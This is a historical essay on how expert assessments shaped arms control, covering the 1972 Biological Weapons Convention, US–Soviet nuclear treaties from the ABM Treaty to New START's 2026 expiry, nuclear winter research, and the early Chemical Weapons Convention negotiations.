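The experts concluded that nobody could predict how long the effects of large-scale use would last or what it would do to society and the environment. The weapons would endanger the country that used them as much as its victim, and any country could acquire them in some form. The experts also took a political position, arguing that an effective and unconditional ban on production would slow the arms race.

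The experts' report to U Thant is close to a full consensus assessment, and closer than the League's 1924 report, whose contributors never agreed on a text. It falls short because U Thant did not ask the experts to estimate how likely a biological war was. He asked for a scientific appraisal of the weapons' effects, so that governments would know the consequences of "their possible use". The experts described how bad a biological war might be, and the ease of acquiring the weapons bears on the chance of one.

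The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1969) is dated 1 July in its catalogue entry, more than four months before Nixon's announcement. Some later accounts place it in the autumn, perhaps because the UN printed a second edition that August.

The World Health Organization (WHO) produced a separate report, which is harder to date. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the WHO first made a submission to the UN experts and later published a report based on it. Guthrie's chronology provisionally lists the WHO's consultants as sending a report to the secretary-general on 28 November 1969, three days after Nixon spoke. *Public health response to biological and chemical weapons* (2004), the second edition of the WHO report, dates the first to 1970. So the UN experts had the WHO's early work in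 the first half of 1969, but Nixon could not have read the published version before he decided.

The WHO's consultants estimated that if an aircraft released 50 kilograms of anthrax upwind of a city of five million people in a developed country, about 250,000 would fall ill and 100,000 of them would die. A small aircraft could carry that load. The diplomats who wrote the treaty in 1971 had access to this estimate.

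### Who used the UN report

Some of the ways the report reached decision-makers are easy to trace. Bennett helped to write it and then chaired Nixon's science panel. Zuckerman, another of the 14, advised the British government while it was promoting its treaty. A letter of 25 August 1969, now in the Meselson Archive (1969), referred Kissinger to the report and the British draft. The Soviet Union and its allies mentioned the report's conclusions in the preamble of the treaty they proposed that September.

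The American papers show less sign of the UN report's influence. The staff summary of Nixon's options does not mention the report, and its arguments do not depend on it. U Thant had also urged governments to affirm that the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas, but American forces were using tear gas in Vietnam, and Nixon exempted it.

Other scientists reached the White House without any report. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) recounts that Kissinger ran into Meselson, a former Harvard colleague, at an airport, and credits Meselson with a petition against biological warfare that more than 5,000 scientists signed. The petition was not a risk assessment. The foundation promotes Nixon's reputation, but it had no obvious reason to invent Meselson's part. Meselson is a good example of how an epistemic community works, because he knew the science,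 the officials and the other scientists.

The British record is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the UN report led to the treaty. In July 1968 Fred Mulley, the British disarmament minister, proposed negotiating on chemical and biological weapons separately. He asked for a UN report on chemical weapons, to give the talks "an international scientific basis". He thought governments could already conclude a treaty on biological weapons, and he circulated a proposal for one on 6 August, more than four months before the General Assembly commissioned the report. The Assembly then extended the report to biological weapons as well.

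So Britain wanted an assessment of chemical weapons, on which governments disagreed, but saw no need for one of biological weapons, which it expected them to give up. Governments banned biological weapons within four years of Mulley's proposal but did not conclude a ban on chemical weapons until the 1990s. Since the same report covered both, having an assessment made little difference to how quickly they agreed, at least in this case.

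| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August 1968 | Britain proposes a treaty on biological weapons |
| 20 December 1968 | The UN General Assembly asks for an expert report |
| 28 May 1969 | Kissinger orders the American review |
| 1 July 1969 | The UN experts' report appears |
| 10 July 1969 | Britain submits a draft treaty |
| 19 September 1969 | The Soviet Union and its allies propose a joint chemical and biological ban |
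| 25 November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons |
| 14 February 1970 | Nixon renounces toxins |
| 30 March 1971 | The Soviet Union and its allies accept a separate biological treaty |
| 10 April 1972 | The convention opens for signature |

### One treaty or two

Moscow at first rejected the British approach. Its delegate in Geneva, Alexei Roshchin, said in July 1969 that a separate treaty on biological weapons would postpone a chemical ban indefinitely and might speed up the chemical arms race. His prediction of a delay was fairly accurate. The Geneva Protocol had covered both kinds of weapon since 1925, and diplomats feared that splitting them would weaken the taboo against gas. Keeping them together also suited Soviet interests, because the Americans had said little in public about their biological programme, were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and would have come under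 pressure in any negotiation about chemicals.

The UN report supported Moscow's case for a joint treaty, because it treated chemical and biological weapons together and called for an end to both. The 1972 convention does not ban chemical weapons, so it covers only part of what the experts recommended.

On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a draft treaty limited to biological weapons and toxins. Their reasons are less well documented than Nixon's. Talks on chemical weapons had stalled, partly because Washington wanted to keep a chemical deterrent and insisted on inspections that Moscow would not accept. The Americans had already given up their biological weapons, so a treaty would hold them to that without any visible sacrifice by the Soviet side. Relations were also improving, and both governments wanted agreements that reflected this. The convention obliges its parties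 to continue negotiating about chemical weapons, which Moscow could cite in defence of the narrower treaty. In August the two governments submitted identical drafts, and the General Assembly approved the resulting text in December.

The three main texts differ in ways that became important later.

| | British draft, July 1969 | Soviet-bloc draft, September 1969 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
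| Weapons | Biological | Chemical and biological | Biological and toxin |
| Use in war | Banned | Left to the Geneva Protocol | Left to the Geneva Protocol |
| Research aimed at production | Banned | No mention | No mention |
| Suspected breach | UN secretary-general investigates claims of use, and other breaches if the Security Council asks | Parties consult each other | Parties consult each other or complain to the Security Council |

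Britain wanted the secretary-general to be able to investigate an alleged attack without waiting for a vote. Under the final text, a complaint goes to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Why nobody insisted on verification

None of these texts provided for routine inspection. U Thant had pointed out that inspection would be difficult because a country could make the agents cheaply, quickly and secretly in a small laboratory. In August 1969, the White House also wrote to Congressman McCarthy that a ban on production and possession raised serious problems of verification. A brewery or vaccine plant has much of the equipment that a weapons plant needs, so inspectors would have had to judge what the staff intended.

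American officials accepted a treaty without inspectors because they thought the United States was giving up nothing. Nixon assured the public that the country would not be open to surprise and that its intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes. As calculated earlier, almost any chance of detection deters cheating when the weapon is worth very little to the cheat. The staff had judged that no nation was known to consider biological weapons even an important part of its security, so they had reason to think that Moscow would also see little value in them.

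### The four questions

An international expert report on the harm from biological weapons existed before the convention, so the claim that governments made the treaty without a prior scientific assessment is wrong if it means that no assessment existed. The report came after Britain had taken its position but before the United States and the Soviet Union had settled theirs. However, the Soviet position changed in 1971 without any new finding about the harm.

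On the third question, whether the report was used, the evidence is mixed. Diplomats cited it, and two of its authors advised key governments. But the papers written for Nixon rest on utility, deterrence and political drawbacks. The preface to SIPRI's study of the disarmament negotiations attributes the American renunciation to public concern, congressional hearings and the president's review, and mentions the UN report as part of a wider growth in public discussion. That seems about right. The report probably made a ban more respectable but was probably not the reason the United States supported one.

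The hardest question is whether governments agreed on the danger. They had long shared a revulsion at biological weapons, and UN experts from both blocs had signed the same conclusions. But the governments disagreed about the weapons' military value, and nobody in Washington appears to have realised this in time.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. American scientists had advised their government that germ weapons had little military use, but in the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, persuaded the Soviet leadership that the new methods of molecular biology could produce better weapons and that the country was falling behind. Officials hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that was supposed to develop medicines and vaccines, and the whole programme eventually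 employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak within a year, but it had no right to inspect the site, and the dispute lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. A team led by Meselson, who had earlier thought the Soviet explanation plausible, visited the city and showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

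It is hard to see how a better scientific assessment of the harm could have prevented this. The Soviet government had its own experts, one of whom had signed the UN report, and it wanted the weapons because they were harmful. A fuller report that included the American trials in the Pacific would have shown Soviet planners that the weapons worked. SIPRI's researchers faced a milder form of this problem when they considered whether their own study would spread dangerous knowledge. They published it, reasoning that secrecy mostly keeps the public ignorant and that governments find such things out for themselves, which was probably true of the Soviet government.

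An assessment of how the military value of biological weapons might change would have been more useful. In 1969 the Americans judged the weapons as they then were, and genetic engineering arrived a few years later. The British warned in the preamble to their draft that scientific progress would increase the risk of biological warfare. But the convention set up no scientific body to monitor that progress, and a single report written in 1969 could not track later developments.

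Work on verification might have helped more than either, but only if Moscow had been willing to accept the results. The Soviet Union had refused more than three inspections a year for the test ban, and it would hardly have opened its vaccine plants. Negotiators who held out for inspections might have ended up with no treaty in 1972, as happened with chemical weapons. Inspections of Soviet plants also could not have solved Soviet distrust of the United States. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans were hiding their programme more carefully. The United States had in fact stopped, but it had offered the Soviet Union no means of checking.

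## US–Soviet nuclear agreements, 1972 to 1991

The United States gave up biological weapons because its officials thought them nearly useless, but both superpowers relied on nuclear missiles for their security. Between 1972 and 1991 they still signed four agreements limiting these missiles that later took effect: the ABM Treaty, the SALT I Interim Agreement, the INF Treaty and START. They also signed SALT II in June 1979 but never ratified it.

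### Why a defence can speed up an arms race

The ABM Treaty limited anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors built to shoot down incoming missiles. The American argument for limiting these defensive weapons is easiest to follow with invented numbers.

Suppose country A thinks that 100 warheads landing on country B would be enough to deter B from attacking, and A has 100 missiles with one warhead each. B then builds a defence that stops half of them. A needs 200 missiles to get 100 through, so it builds 100 more. B has paid for a defence, but 100 warheads would still land on it.

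B could also end up worse off, because A does not know how well the defence works. A's planners might cautiously assume that it stops three warheads in four, and increase their arsenal to 400 missiles. If it stops only one in four, 300 warheads would land on B, three times as many as before B built the defence.

Missile defences make a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose country A has 400 missiles and country B has 60 interceptors. If A fired all its missiles, the interceptors would hardly help B. But if B struck first and destroyed 340 of A's missiles on the ground, B might hope to stop the other 60. A would know this, so in a crisis it would have a reason to fire early.

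The argument for limiting missile defenses assumes that everyone knows what a warhead does to a city. Its weak points are the predictions that the rival will respond to defenses by building more missiles, and that missiles will cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Scientists and engineers could advise on both predictions, but neither is an estimate of harm.

### Glassboro

By 1966 the Soviet Union was deploying interceptors around Moscow, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a missile defence too. According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), Robert McNamara told President Johnson that missile defence was one of five major issues he and the Chiefs had not settled. Johnson called a larger meeting for January. The attendance list in the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) includes all four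 men who had served as the president's science adviser since 1957, and all three who had directed the Pentagon's research. One of them, Herbert York, later recalled that they all advised against a defence aimed at Soviet missiles.

In June 1967 Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* compiles what they said about missiles. Johnson pressed for a date for talks. Over lunch McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons, but Kosygin seems to have thought he was proposing to stop defensive weapons and leave offensive ones alone. He asked what mankind could hope to gain from that. He also said he was shocked by a recent speech in which McNamara had described offensive weapons as cheaper than defensive ones, because he saw this as a commercial approach to the problem.

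Kosygin had reason to want interceptors, since they kill nobody and his country had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War. He also had political reasons to put off talks, and told Johnson that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Johnson said he had held off authorising a full American system to leave time for an agreement.

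The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused by McNamara's lecture on why missile defences were destabilising. Within six weeks of the summit, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, told an American official that a diplomat could hardly hold his own on the subject, because opponents of an agreement raised technical points that he could not dispute, according to the official's letter (National Security Archive, 1967). The official took these opponents to be the Soviet military and understood that the Soviet government had debated the matter at length. Dobrynin thought that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone.

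### The scientists and the Senate

In September 1967 the Johnson administration announced a "thin" missile defence called Sentinel, which McNamara presented as protection against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch. The government had heard its scientists' advice and went ahead with a system anyway, though a smaller one than the Joint Chiefs wanted.

The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe argued against missile defence in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They wrote that an attacker could defeat such a system cheaply, for instance by using lightweight decoys that look like warheads to radar, or by exploding a warhead early to blind the radar. They also expected the Soviet Union to respond to even a light defence by adding missiles. Officials had known much of this for years, but the article brought it to the public.

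Other scientists campaigned over where the interceptors would go. *Stopping Sentinel* (2019) describes how a researcher named Mack wrote to local newspapers and city officials to find out where the Army planned to put them. By early summer 1968 he had told a congressman that at least seven of the first ten sites were very close to population centres. Many residents who had no opinion on strategic stability did not want nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs.

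Experts were less certain about the engineering than the public debate suggested. According to Time's *The ABM*, Jerome Wiesner, a former science adviser, complained that both sides lacked vital data and "just pick some numbers that seem rational". President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in 1969, moving the interceptors away from cities to protect missile silos. That August the Senate split 50 to 50 on stopping Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew voted to keep it. After such a close vote, Nixon could not count on Congress to fund a larger system.

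### What the 1972 agreements limited

In July 1968 Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to negotiate, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August delayed the talks. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the number of Soviet land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks. The United States had added none since 1967. Washington wanted to slow the Soviet buildup, while Moscow wanted recognition as an equal and a limit on American defences.

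The two sides disagreed about which weapons to count. The Soviet delegates wanted to include every weapon that could reach the other side's territory, which would have covered American bombers in Europe but not the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. When that failed, they proposed a treaty on missile defences alone. A compromise of May 1971 combined a permanent treaty on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) with a temporary freeze on offensive missiles, and Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed both in Moscow a year later.

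| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ABM sites | 2, cut to 1 in 1974 | 2, cut to 1 in 1974 |
| Interceptors at each site | 100 | 100 |
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
| Maximum submarine missile launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Long-range bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads per missile | No limit | No limit |

Under the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), each country could defend its capital and one field of missile silos. Neither could build a defence of its whole territory, or develop interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The treaty also restricted radars, because large ones take years to build and would be the slowest part of a secret nationwide defence. A 1974 protocol limited each country to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and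 the United States kept its site at the North Dakota silos, where the Army shut down its Safeguard missile defence system in 1976.

Each side had to scrap older launchers to reach the submarine figures in the protocol, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reproduces. The Soviet lead in launchers drew criticism in Washington, but Kissinger told senators the situation was on balance advantageous, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The United States had more bombers and was fitting its missiles with several warheads each.

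### Why the agreements left out multiple warheads

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) are warheads that travel on one missile and strike separate targets. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and one warhead has a 70% chance of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys 70 silos, leaving its enemy with 30 missiles and itself with none. With three warheads per missile, it can aim two at every silo by firing only 67 missiles. Nine enemy silos survive on average, and the attacker still has 33 missiles carrying 99 warheads.

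The objection that missile defences rewarded a first strike applied even more strongly to MIRVs. The working paper *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* describes a dispute within the US government, in which State Department officials supported a MIRV ban and the White House and the Pentagon opposed it. In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban that would have stopped test flights but not production. It required on-site inspection, which Moscow was unlikely to accept. The Soviet Union proposed to stop production but not test flights. The United States had already tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not, so the American proposal would have preserved the American lead and the Soviet proposal would have removed it.

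The United States deployed its first MIRVed missiles two months later. By 1975 the Soviet Union was deploying its own, which were larger and could carry more warheads. Kissinger tried to win Soviet concessions on MIRVs during 1973 and 1974, and later said he wished he had thought the matter through more carefully at the start.

American officials had justified MIRVs partly as a way to get through Soviet defences, but the United States kept deploying them after the ABM Treaty had limited those defences to a token level. Under the action-reaction model of the arms race, that limit should have slowed the offensive build-up. It didn't, which suggests that the weapons had other supporters and purposes.

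### Ideas or advantage

The political scientist Emanuel Adler gives the fullest account of how expert ideas led to the ABM Treaty. No one had experienced a war between two nuclear-armed states, so leaders had to rely on theories. These came from an American epistemic community of strategists and scientists who moved between universities, the RAND Corporation and government. They persuaded American officials and then passed their ideas to their Soviet counterparts, and both governments wrote those ideas into the treaty.

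Research on Soviet scientists supports the second half of this story well. Matthew Evangelista, another political scientist, traced their contacts with Americans through Pugwash and a smaller study group led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. When American scientists argued against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, most of the Soviet participants were unconvinced, but by 1967 some had changed their minds. That July, a month after Glassboro, the physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership in favour of an American proposal for a moratorium on ABMs. The leadership refused to let him publish his views. But Dobrynin's complaint about technical arguments shows why physicists could matter, because they could answer the generals in a way that diplomats could not.

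Nixon does not fit Adler's account well. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* shows that he and Kissinger had not wanted the treaty's tight limits. In 1970 the United States offered to restrict ABMs to the defence of capitals, and Kissinger apparently expected a refusal. But Soviet leaders had decided that a race to build missile defences was not in their interest, and the offer would let them keep their system around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger spent the next year or so trying to get more sites, according to another National Security Archive collection. Congress would have been reluctant to pay for a defence of Washington, D.C., in any case.

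*Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), apparently from Kissinger's office, lists criticisms of the treaty that officials expected. One was that it left the United States with a "worthless ICBM defense and useless Washington defense". Another was that the Moscow system gave the Soviet Union some protection against China, Britain and France.

Historians who stress advantage mean different things by it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* finds that the ABM Treaty served people who wanted disarmament, stability or advantage all at once, partly because each group expected to benefit at a different time. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers' search for stability cannot explain the talks, and that both governments used arms control to contain threats to their joint dominance, including a nuclear-armed West Germany, the spread of nuclear weapons to poorer countries,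 and restless allies. American presidents also kept improving their forces to reassure those allies. Schelling himself complained in 1985 that arms control had gone wrong since the early 1970s by neglecting the race in technology.

Experts seem to have supplied the idea that defences were dangerous, but not the will to act on it consistently. The idea had little effect on MIRVs, where it conflicted with an American advantage, and more on defences, where Senate opinion, cost and Soviet preferences also favoured limits. The Soviet change of mind between 1967 and 1970 is the best evidence for Adler's argument. But in those same years the United States announced two defence systems and the Soviet Union nearly caught up in missiles, so Soviet leaders could have concluded without American scientists' influence that a ban on defences was now in their interest.

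### The missiles in Europe

The events that led to the INF Treaty began in the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union started replacing its ageing medium-range missiles with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. The SS-20 could reach all of Western Europe but not the United States. West European governments feared that the United States would hesitate to use its long-range missiles to defend them, because doing so would invite an attack on American cities.

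On 12 December 1979 the NATO countries decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles) and to offer to negotiate limits on both sides' weapons. The plan provoked some of the largest protests in postwar Europe, including one of about 300,000 people in Bonn in October 1981. Five weeks later President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its medium-range missiles, a proposal that became known as the zero option.

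Many people at the time, including some of Reagan's own officials, assumed that Moscow would refuse, since it would be giving up missiles it already had in exchange for missiles NATO had not yet deployed. Moscow did refuse, and Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive. The protests probably helped put the talks on the agenda but did not stop the deployment.

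Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. He and Reagan met at Reykjavik in October 1986 and nearly agreed to cut all long-range forces by half and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. They even discussed getting rid of all nuclear weapons. The summit failed because Gorbachev would agree only if Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences in space, was confined to the laboratory for ten years.

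On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev separated medium-range missiles from the rest of the arms control package, and the two governments signed a treaty on them that December. Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's 1981 proposal, widened to cover missiles with ranges down to 500 km. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

Gorbachev's reasons for the change are still disputed. Soviet military spending was a heavy burden, and the Pershing II could reach the western Soviet Union within minutes. Evangelista gives much of the credit to Soviet scientists such as the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who told Gorbachev that he could defeat a space-based defence cheaply with decoys and extra missiles, and so didn't need to make other agreements depend on limiting it. Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, made the same point at a forum in Moscow two weeks before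 the announcement. American physicists had reached a similar view of SDI. In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) judged that it was unlikely ever to protect the whole country and would greatly expand the arms race.

The scientists' advice on SDI was about military utility, as in 1969. It appears to have mattered more in Moscow than in Washington. The arms negotiator Paul Nitze suggested giving up parts of SDI in return for a treaty, and *The Strategic Concept* says Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and others were suspicious of him for it. They thought Nixon and Kissinger had made the same mistake in 1972.

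### On-site inspection

The 1972 agreements relied on "national technical means" of verification, chiefly satellites, so neither country had to give the other access to its territory. Both promised not to interfere with these means or hide weapons from them. This worked for silos and submarines, which are large and easy to photograph, but worked badly for small mobile missiles like the SS-20.

The INF Treaty gave each side the right to inspect the other's missile bases at short notice for 13 years, up to 20 times a year at first, then 15 and finally 10. Each could also station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. In 1963 the Soviet Union had refused to allow more than three inspections a year under a test ban.

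Soviet and American scientists had already tried inspection on a small scale. In 1986 Velikhov arranged for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install earthquake recorders near the main Soviet nuclear test site. American seismologists began working there that July. Evangelista thinks this helped break the Soviet habit of secrecy. Scientists were not the only ones pushing for inspection, since the Soviet Union also accepted inspections of large military exercises in a European agreement that September.

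The United States had demanded inspections of almost any place at any time, but it drew back in 1987 when Moscow seemed willing to accept them, because intelligence agencies and defence companies had their own secrets to protect and did not want Soviet inspectors in American plants. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which monitoring reveals too much. It had been easy to overlook while the Soviets were refusing inspections.

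### START

Reagan proposed deep cuts in long-range forces in May 1982, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks began that June and took nine years. The treaty that Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed on 31 July 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles. It also halved the number of the largest Soviet missiles, which worried American planners most, and limited them to 1,540 warheads in total.

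Actual warhead totals could exceed START I's limits because a bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it held. This rule suited the United States, which had the larger bomber force. The treaty also provided for a dozen types of inspection and regular exchanges of data.

Gorbachev's retreat on missile defence also made START possible. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Americans that the Soviet Union would no longer make START depend on an agreement about space weapons. The Soviet Union broke up five months after START was signed, and the treaty entered into force only in December 1994, after Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had agreed to give up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

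### Nuclear winter

Between the zero option and the INF Treaty, scientists announced that nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, a harm that governments had not considered. If a new scientific finding could change the course of arms control, this one should have.

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war would produce enough smoke to darken much of the Northern Hemisphere. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues extended this work in the journal *Science* in December 1983. They argued that burning cities would send soot above the rain that normally washes it out of the atmosphere, and that the soot would absorb sunlight, cooling the ground and causing crops to fail. In several of their simulated wars of thousands of megatons, light fell to a few per cent of normal and temperatures in continental interiors dropped to between −15°C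 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons on major city centres might bring months of frost in summer. Sagan suggested that the danger might begin somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, far fewer than the tens of thousands the superpowers had.

Other scientists quickly found weaknesses in the model, which treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, without winds, seasons or the oceans, whose stored heat would soften the cooling. Nobody knew how much soot a burning city produces or how much of it would rain out. In 1986 Stanley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that a three-dimensional model with oceans showed northern land cooling by about 12°C in midsummer, compared with about 35°C in the first estimate. They thought human extinction very unlikely but still expected severe damage to agriculture, since a few degrees of cooling at the wrong time can ruin a rice or wheat crop.

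In 1985 the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment, an international scientific body, published a review concluding that hunger after a large nuclear war could kill more people than the explosions. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries took part, including Soviet and American researchers. The review was nearly a consensus assessment, but scientists, not governments, had requested it. Governments did commission an assessment through the UN General Assembly, and the secretary-general presented the experts' report in 1988.

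There is little evidence that research on nuclear winter influenced US policy. A National Research Council study funded by the Defense Department found in 1984 that severe climatic effects were a clear possibility but very uncertain. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Congress in March 1985 that the prospect strengthened the case for deterrence and for the Strategic Defense Initiative. Reagan himself was more impressed. In February 1985 he told the *New York Times* that many reputable scientists expected a nuclear war to have no winner, and he recalled that volcanic eruptions in the 19th century had brought snow in July. But he had proposed the zero option in 1981 and cuts in long-range weapons in 1982, before the nuclear winter finding.

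The evidence that nuclear winter research influenced policy is somewhat stronger for Moscow. The Soviet researchers Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov had run their own climate model in 1983, so Soviet leaders did not have to rely on American findings. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, a goal that arms race logic does not require. In a 2000 interview, he said that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. This is direct testimony from the man who made the decision, but he gave it 14 years later and had reason to describe his motives generously.

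Nuclear winter may have strengthened the wish for cuts, but strategic calculation set their size. A government that took Sagan's threshold seriously would have wanted the two countries to hold fewer than 2,000 warheads in total. START allowed them 12,000, not counting the extra bombs on bombers or any short-range weapons. The INF Treaty removed only a few per cent of all nuclear warheads.

### What governments knew, and from whom

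In 1967, five years before the first agreements, the UN published a unanimous study by 12 experts, including an American and a Soviet scientist, on the effects of nuclear weapons and the cost of acquiring them. The United States had already suggested freezing missile numbers in January 1964. The study's main purpose was to discourage other countries from building a bomb, and neither the Glassboro exchanges nor the arguments over Safeguard seem to have depended on it.

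The governments did agree on the danger. The preambles of the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty both state that nuclear war "would have devastating consequences for all mankind". At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They had learned this from Hiroshima, nuclear tests and military briefings. Reagan had also learned it from *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. He watched it in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed.

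For expert knowledge, negotiators relied daily on secret national intelligence estimates of how many missiles the rival had, how accurate they were and what it might build next. The *SALT I* agreement (1972) contains no figure for land-based missiles, only a promise not to start building new launchers after 1 July 1972. The figure of 1,618 for the Soviet Union was an American estimate. During the talks, a Soviet general asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues, who were not supposed to know about them.

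A government could distort such intelligence estimates in private, which it could not do with the UN's reports. In 1969 the Pentagon, which wanted to build the Safeguard missile defense system, argued that the Soviet SS-9 missile could aim its three warheads independently and so threatened American silos. CIA analysts doubted this. Richard Helms, the agency's director, removed a passage from that year's estimate after Defense Secretary Melvin Laird's office objected. The analysts turned out to be right, but outside experts could not check their work at the time.

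The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements despite secrecy because each side needed to trust only its own estimates. From 1987 they also exchanged official data and sent inspectors to check it.

### The end of New START

The United States and Russia replaced START with New START in 2010, limiting each to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed. The parties extended the treaty in 2021 for the five years its text allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, citing American support for that country.

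New START expired on 5 February 2026. The ABM and INF treaties had already ended, and no treaty now limits the size of American or Russian nuclear forces.

Since 2007, several groups using modern climate models have found that soot from a large nuclear war could cool the Earth for about a decade, and that even a regional war could damage harvests worldwide. The limits lapsed despite these findings, because the war in Ukraine had ruined US–Russian relations and because the United States wanted China, whose arsenal is growing, to join any new agreement.

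## The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention obliged its parties to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and they took another 20 years to agree. The harm these weapons caused was already known. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, around 100,000 of them fatal. Those figures come from *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a guide that the UN's disarmament research institute published during the talks.

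### Why gas was harder to give up than germs

Western governments said they treated chemical and biological weapons differently because armies had used gas repeatedly and thought it worked, whereas germs seemed too unpredictable for the battlefield. A hidden stock of gas would therefore be a real military advantage, so a ban would need strict inspection. As in the earlier worked example, the more a weapon is worth to its holder, the higher the chance of detection has to be to deter cheating.

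Bernauer is somewhat sceptical of the argument about verification, because military staffs also wanted to keep the weapons. Many people believed that gas was not used on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War because both sides had it. The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, but in 1973 the Army announced plans for "binary" ones, in which two less toxic chemicals mix to form a nerve agent on the way to the target. Congress refused to pay for them until 1985, and final assembly of the first shells began in December 1987.

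France also wanted a deterrent, so in 1987 it proposed allowing every party to keep a "security stockpile" of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tons for most of the ten years the larger powers would take to destroy theirs. Nearly all the other delegations objected that this would spread chemical weapons, and President Mitterrand withdrew the proposal in September 1988.

Verification was still difficult. Nerve agents came out of German pesticide research, and they share some ingredients with pesticides. A modern chemical plant may be able to switch products quickly, and satellites cannot detect what is in its pipes. In 1972 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a treaty modelled on the biological one, with no international inspection, but most Western governments would not accept it. In 1974 Japan suggested first banning the chemicals that inspectors knew how to check, then adding others as their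 methods improved. American and Soviet negotiators met privately from 1976 to 1980 and agreed that a ban should cover all chemical weapons, but the talks stopped when relations worsened.

### Inspection on demand

Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva on 18 April 1984, according to the Federation of American Scientists, although in 1983 he had twice broken tied Senate votes in favour of producing new nerve gas. Under the draft, a party could request an inspection of another's government facilities at 48 hours' notice, and the host could not refuse. Requests would go through a panel of five countries that included both superpowers.

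The draft put private premises under a weaker rule that allowed inspections to be refused, because the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Since the Soviet state owned its chemical industry, the strict rule would have covered far more of Soviet industry than of American. In 1986 the United States extended the strict rule to private firms that supplied its government.

Moscow rejected the draft immediately. A Soviet publication, now on the Marxists Internet Archive, called it "the same old ploy" and accused Washington of trying to rule out progress. The suspicion was understandable, since some of Reagan's officials had expected Moscow to refuse his zero option for missiles in Europe. But later in 1984, delegates in Geneva used the American draft as the basis for a joint text, which they called the "rolling text" because they updated it after every session.

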